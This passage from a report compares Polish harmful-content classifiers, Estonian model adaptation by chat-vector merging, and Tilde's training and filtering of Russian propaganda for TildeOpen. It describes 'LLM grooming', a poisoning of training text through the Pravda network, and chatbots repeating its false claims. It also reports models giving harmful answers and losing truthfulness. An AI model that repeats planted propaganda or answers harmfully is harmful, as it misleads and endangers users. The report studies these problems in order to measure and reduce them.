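The researchers trained HerBERT, a small Polish language model, as a classifier. They trained one version only on the Polish examples with corrected labels, and another on those plus about 143,500 examples from two translated English collections. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall with both missed harms and false alarms. A perfect score is 1.

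| Classifier | Ordinary text | Altered text |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, original Polish data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| HerBERT, translated data added | 0.935 | 0.879 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen (multilingual) | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with category definitions | 0.859 | 0.803 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.840 | 0.753 |

HerBERT, with about 124 million parameters, beat Llama Guard 3, which is roughly 65 times its size. HerBERT's lead over PolyGuard-Qwen, which was also trained on Polish, is tiny on ordinary text but larger on altered text. The version of HerBERT trained only on the original Polish data lost hardly any accuracy on altered text.

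The original data may have an unfair advantage here because the training and test texts came from the same collection. On a different test, translated from English, the version trained only on the original Polish data scored 0.678, below Llama Guard's 0.784. Adding the translated training data raised its score to 0.828. The best training mixture therefore depends on the texts the classifier will be used on.

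The second classifier is Bielik Guard (Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues, 2026). Over 1,500 volunteers labelled 6,885 texts from social media and from real requests to Polish chatbots. Each text received seven or eight ratings on average. If two thirds of the volunteers who rated a text considered it hateful, the classifier was trained on a value of about 0.67 rather than a simple yes, which preserves disagreement about what counts as hate.

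Bielik Guard covers hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm. It detects self-harm and sexual content best and hate worst. The developers want applications to respond to signs of self-harm with details of a Polish helpline instead of just blocking the message. They left out disinformation because judging it requires facts that can change.

Bielik Guard has more trouble with altered text. The small version's F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.638, and the larger version's fell from 0.791 to 0.694. These scores measure how well it assigns five categories on its own test set, so they can't be compared directly with PL-Guard's.

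Wróbel and colleagues then ran several classifiers on 3,000 randomly chosen requests to Polish chatbots and had people check every request that at least one classifier flagged. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

| Classifier | Requests flagged | Actually harmful | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik Guard, small | 85 | 66 | 19 | 78% |
| HerBERT-PL-Guard | 206 | 65 | 141 | 32% |
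| Llama Guard 3 8B | 323 | 44 | 279 | 14% |

HerBERT-PL-Guard, the released version of Krasnodębska's classifier, has 32% precision despite its excellent F1 score, mostly because harmful requests are rare. If it wrongly flags 4.7% of harmless texts, it raises about 9 false alarms among the 200 harmless texts in its own test set, compared with hundreds of correct warnings. At the same error rate, it raises about 140 false alarms among nearly 3,000 mostly harmless requests.

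The comparison favours Bielik Guard in some ways. Part of its training data also came from requests to Polish chatbots. The annotators judged each classifier by its own categories, so the 66 and 65 harmful requests may not be the same. No one checked the requests that no classifier flagged, so the number of harmful requests each classifier missed is unknown.

In a different test, on 520 toxic prompts that were nearly all about crime, the small version of Bielik Guard detected only 56% of the harmful labels. An earlier version had detected 70%, but the developers then raised the threshold for crime to reduce false alarms. This may be sensible for a general chatbot, but the operators of a service for teenagers might accept more false alarms to miss fewer harms.

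### Adapting Llama and Apertus to Estonian

The Estonian project focused on language. Dorkin and colleagues started from the pretrained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus 8B, a Swiss model with broader language coverage. Their main training mixture had 35.7 billion tokens, only 8.6 billion of them Estonian. The rest was English text, mathematics, code and instruction examples, included to preserve the models' existing abilities.

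The researchers then did instruction tuning on 766,000 examples, mostly in English, and preference training with DPO. The preference data included no Estonian set made for the project, and the researchers relied on good behavior carrying over from other languages.

The final step, chat-vector merging, needs no further training. Meta publishes Llama both as a pretrained model and as a finished assistant. Subtracting one set of parameters from the other gives the change that Meta's own chat training made, and the researchers added half of that change to their Estonian model:

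$$
\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{Estonian}}+0.5\,(\theta_{\text{Meta chat}}-\theta_{\text{Meta pretrained}})
$$

For example, if Meta's training had raised a parameter from 0.20 to 0.30, merging would raise the same parameter in the Estonian model by 0.05. The researchers left out the layer that turns tokens into numbers. They did the same with the Swiss developers' two versions of Apertus.

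| Test | Llama 3.1 | Llama EstLLM, unmerged | Llama EstLLM, merged | Apertus | Apertus EstLLM, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonian: following instructions | 38.0 | 51.7 | 61.4 | 54.8 | 56.1 |
| Estonian: national exams | 50.0 | 50.9 | 63.3 | 55.2 | 60.2 |
| Estonian: grammar | 65.7 | 69.2 | 83.1 | 51.2 | 71.3 |
| Estonian: TruthfulQA | 43.7 | 35.3 | 37.9 | 36.6 | 43.0 |
| English: following instructions | 81.1 | 75.3 | 81.7 | 78.1 | 71.0 |
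| English: school maths | 77.1 | 72.0 | 77.3 | 56.8 | 55.9 |
| English: general knowledge | 69.6 | 63.9 | 66.1 | 61.1 | 59.5 |
| English: TruthfulQA | 52.4 | 36.6 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 41.7 |

The gains in Estonian are large, especially for Llama, which started out weaker in the language. Merging also improved the Estonian results, although Meta's own assistant is poor at Estonian. Dorkin and colleagues suggest that the change added by merging carries general skills, such as following instructions, that work in any language. In blind comparisons, Estonian speakers preferred the merged version of Llama to the unmerged one.

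TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, is the closest thing to an honesty test in the study. The Llama version lost 16 points on it in English and nearly 6 in Estonian. Merging restored most of the other English abilities but not this one. Further training in a language can therefore make a model more fluent but less truthful, although the merged Apertus version improved on TruthfulQA in both languages. The study doesn't establish why the two differed, and the Estonian questions were translated, so they may not cover misconceptions common in Estonia.

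The EstLLM researchers did not test refusals in Estonian before or after the adaptation, and they did no dedicated safety training. They warn users not to assume that the models are as safe as the original assistants. This warning is worth taking seriously because PLLuM's instruct version of the same 8B Llama gave harmful answers to 79% of the Polish prompts. EstLLM had different training data and some preference training, so its rate of harmful answers could be much lower.

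Merging might restore some of Meta's refusals, but Meta never tuned those for Estonian, and they carried over poorly to Latvian in the RefusEU tests. RefusEU has no Estonian prompts, so someone would first have to write or translate some. It would then take fairly little work to test whether merging restores refusals, by running the prompts in Estonian and English on Meta's assistant and on EstLLM with and without merging.

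### TildeOpen's balanced training

Tilde chose a more expensive approach, training its TildeOpen model from scratch on 2 trillion tokens with a European supercomputer in Finland. The model supports 34 European languages. Its developers designed the tokenizer so that the same sentence takes about as many tokens in Latvian as in German or Russian. As a result, processing Latvian takes less computation than in most models.

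The main difficulty was the shortage of text. Bergmanis and colleagues had 9.8 billion tokens of Latvian and 397 billion of English. They repeated the Latvian text up to about two and a half times, but English still outweighed it 17 to 1. They therefore divided the training into three phases:

| Phase | Tokens | Mix of languages |
|---|---|---|
| First | 150 billion | Roughly equal |
| Middle | 1,350 billion | Closer to the amount of text available |
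| Last | 500 billion | Roughly equal |

The middle phase lets the model learn from the much larger supply of English, German and French text. Returning to an equal mix at the end keeps those languages from dominating the finished model.

Professional editors marked mistakes in a few thousand words of Latvian from each of three models. TildeOpen made fewer than one mistake per 100 words, EuroLLM, another European model, made three, and Google's Gemma 2 made almost ten. TildeOpen also made the fewest mistakes in Estonian. But it came second of the three on knowledge, scoring 66.6% on national school exams in their original languages, compared with 71.2% for Gemma 2 and 62.5% for EuroLLM. All three were pretrained models, and Gemma 2 dates from 2024.

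### The Pravda network and the chatbots

Tilde also tried to keep Russian state propaganda out of the training text. One of its main concerns was the Pravda network, a group of websites that republishes pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had more than 190 sites. By one count, the network published over 3.6 million articles that year.

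Researchers suspect that the articles are written mainly for the programs that collect training text, since few people read them, a tactic they call "LLM grooming". A 2025 audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, seemed to show that the tactic worked. According to Bergmanis and colleagues, the audit found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

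The auditors asked specifically about false claims that the network had spread, so the result doesn't mean that a third of all chatbot answers about Ukraine contain propaganda. It also doesn't prove that grooming caused the errors. A chatbot with web search could have found the articles while answering, and in that case cleaning the training text would not have helped. The network's material does reach training collections, though, since DFRLab found some in Common Crawl.

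Newer models have also replaced the chatbots in the audit. The Estonian Language Institute's more recent 2026 test of resistance to Russian narratives includes questions in Estonian, but it used different claims and a different grading method, so we can't tell from its results whether the one-third rate has risen or fallen. Chupilkin's finding that answers in Latvian and Estonian strongly favoured Ukraine is mildly reassuring, but agreeing with general statements about the war is easier than recognising an invented news story about a particular Ukrainian official.

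### How Tilde filtered the Russian text

Tilde used two filters. The first removed whole websites, in every language, if they appeared on lists of unsafe or unreliable sources. The removed sites included the Pravda network, Russian state media under EU sanctions, and sites blocked by Latvia's media regulator.

The developers still found a lot of anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda in the remaining Russian text. They used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by shared words, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

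Bergmanis and colleagues defend this unusual step by citing Russian law. People who publicly oppose the invasion can face up to 15 years in prison, and the state also restricts what people may publish about LGBT rights. Russian web text on these subjects therefore gives a distorted picture of what Russian speakers think.

A topic filter can catch propaganda on unlisted websites, where Waight and colleagues found most of the copied Chinese state material. But Tilde applied the topic filter only to Russian, so a copied article in Latvian or Polish could still get through. The filter also deletes good material, including essays by Russian critics of the war and ordinary history articles. The developers acknowledge that they may have lost cultural nuance, for example from online forums.

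Nobody has measured whether the filtering changed the model's answers. Training a second model without the filter would have cost too much, and the developers ran no tests of safety or political bias. They warn that TildeOpen may still repeat Russian propaganda. Deleting text about the war could leave the model less able to rebut false claims in Russian, although it can still learn the facts from its other languages. A cheaper experiment would be to train two small models, one with the filter and one without, and ask both about the Pravda network's claims in Latvian and Russian.

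Bergmanis and colleagues say they did not test for bias because they found no established benchmark that included Latvian, Lithuanian or Estonian, and they didn't want to translate American questions about stereotypes. That is a fair reason not to test for bias, but it applies less to refusals, because RefusEU includes Latvian.

TildeOpen is a base model, meaning it has only been pretrained. The developers fine-tuned a version for translation, but a chatbot would still need instruction tuning and safety training, which removing propaganda can't replace.

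TildeOpen's good Latvian might help it learn more from Latvian safety examples than the small Llama did in the RefusEU experiments.

### Which project shows a benefit from local safety data

Of the work in the three countries, only the Polish work offers evidence that safety training in the local language helps. The clearest evidence comes from Krasnodębska and colleagues, who retrained Llama Guard 3 on 6,487 Polish examples with human-checked labels and no translated data. Its F1 score on their Polish test rose from 0.840 to 0.889. PLLuM's drop in harmful answers is far larger, but it shows only that safety training with Polish data works, not that the data had to be Polish. The models trained on English preferences were also competitive on safety, and Kocoń and colleagues don't report separate attack success rates for them.

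EstLLM provides evidence only of improved Estonian, and its Llama version raises a concern about truthfulness. TildeOpen also provides evidence only of improved language ability, because the effect of its propaganda filter is unknown.
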